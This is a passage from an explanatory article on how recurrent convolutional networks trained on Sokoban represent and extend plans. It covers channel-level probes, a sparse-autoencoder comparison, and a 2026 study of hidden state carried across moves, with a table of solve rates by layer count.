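The network's design almost certainly made it easier to interpret. In an ordinary recurrent network, nothing links a unit to a place, so Wijmans and colleagues had to train a decoder to find free space among 3,072 numbers. The Sokoban network has separate numbers for each square, and its 3-by-3 kernel is well suited to representing a push from one square to the next. Because the same kernel applies everywhere, a researcher who understands it at one square understands it at every other square, except at the edges of the board.

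The design does not determine what each channel means, though, so training could have spread "push right" over many channels. Taufeeque and colleagues checked for this in 2024 with sparse autoencoders, which can find directions that combine several channels. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel, and for the player's next action, single channels scored an average of 5.9 percentage points higher than the autoencoder features.

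Bush and colleagues report similar evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but that game also takes place on a grid. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment. A network whose memory has no spatial layout might store a plan in a form much harder to recognise, or use a different method.

### Plans that grow from move to move

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (September 2026), Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues extend the work to players that update their memory only once per move. They trained Sokoban players with different numbers of convolutional LSTM layers. Some players carried their hidden state from move to move, and others reset it before each move. The table gives the share of test levels solved by the largest players, which all used roughly the same amount of computation per move.

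| Layers | State carried over | No state carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

Carrying the state over greatly helped players with few layers, even though the board is fully visible. This fits the idea that the memory gives the network time to compute. Each layer's convolution moves information only one square, so a shallow network without memory is unlikely to connect a distant box and target before it must act. With 16 layers, the players without memory did better.

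Anokhin and colleagues then used Bush and colleagues' probes to compare two players with memory, one with two layers and one with four. They set the probes so that about 93% of the predicted directions were correct, and measured how much of each player's future route the probes recovered. The four-layer player's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer player's caught up within a few moves, and both players solved almost the same share of levels.

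The comparison supports the view that these networks continue a plan from one move to the next, even without repeated updates before each move. Anokhin and colleagues did not alter the decoded plans or look for path channels and extension kernels, so it is still unknown whether their players build plans by the same mechanism.
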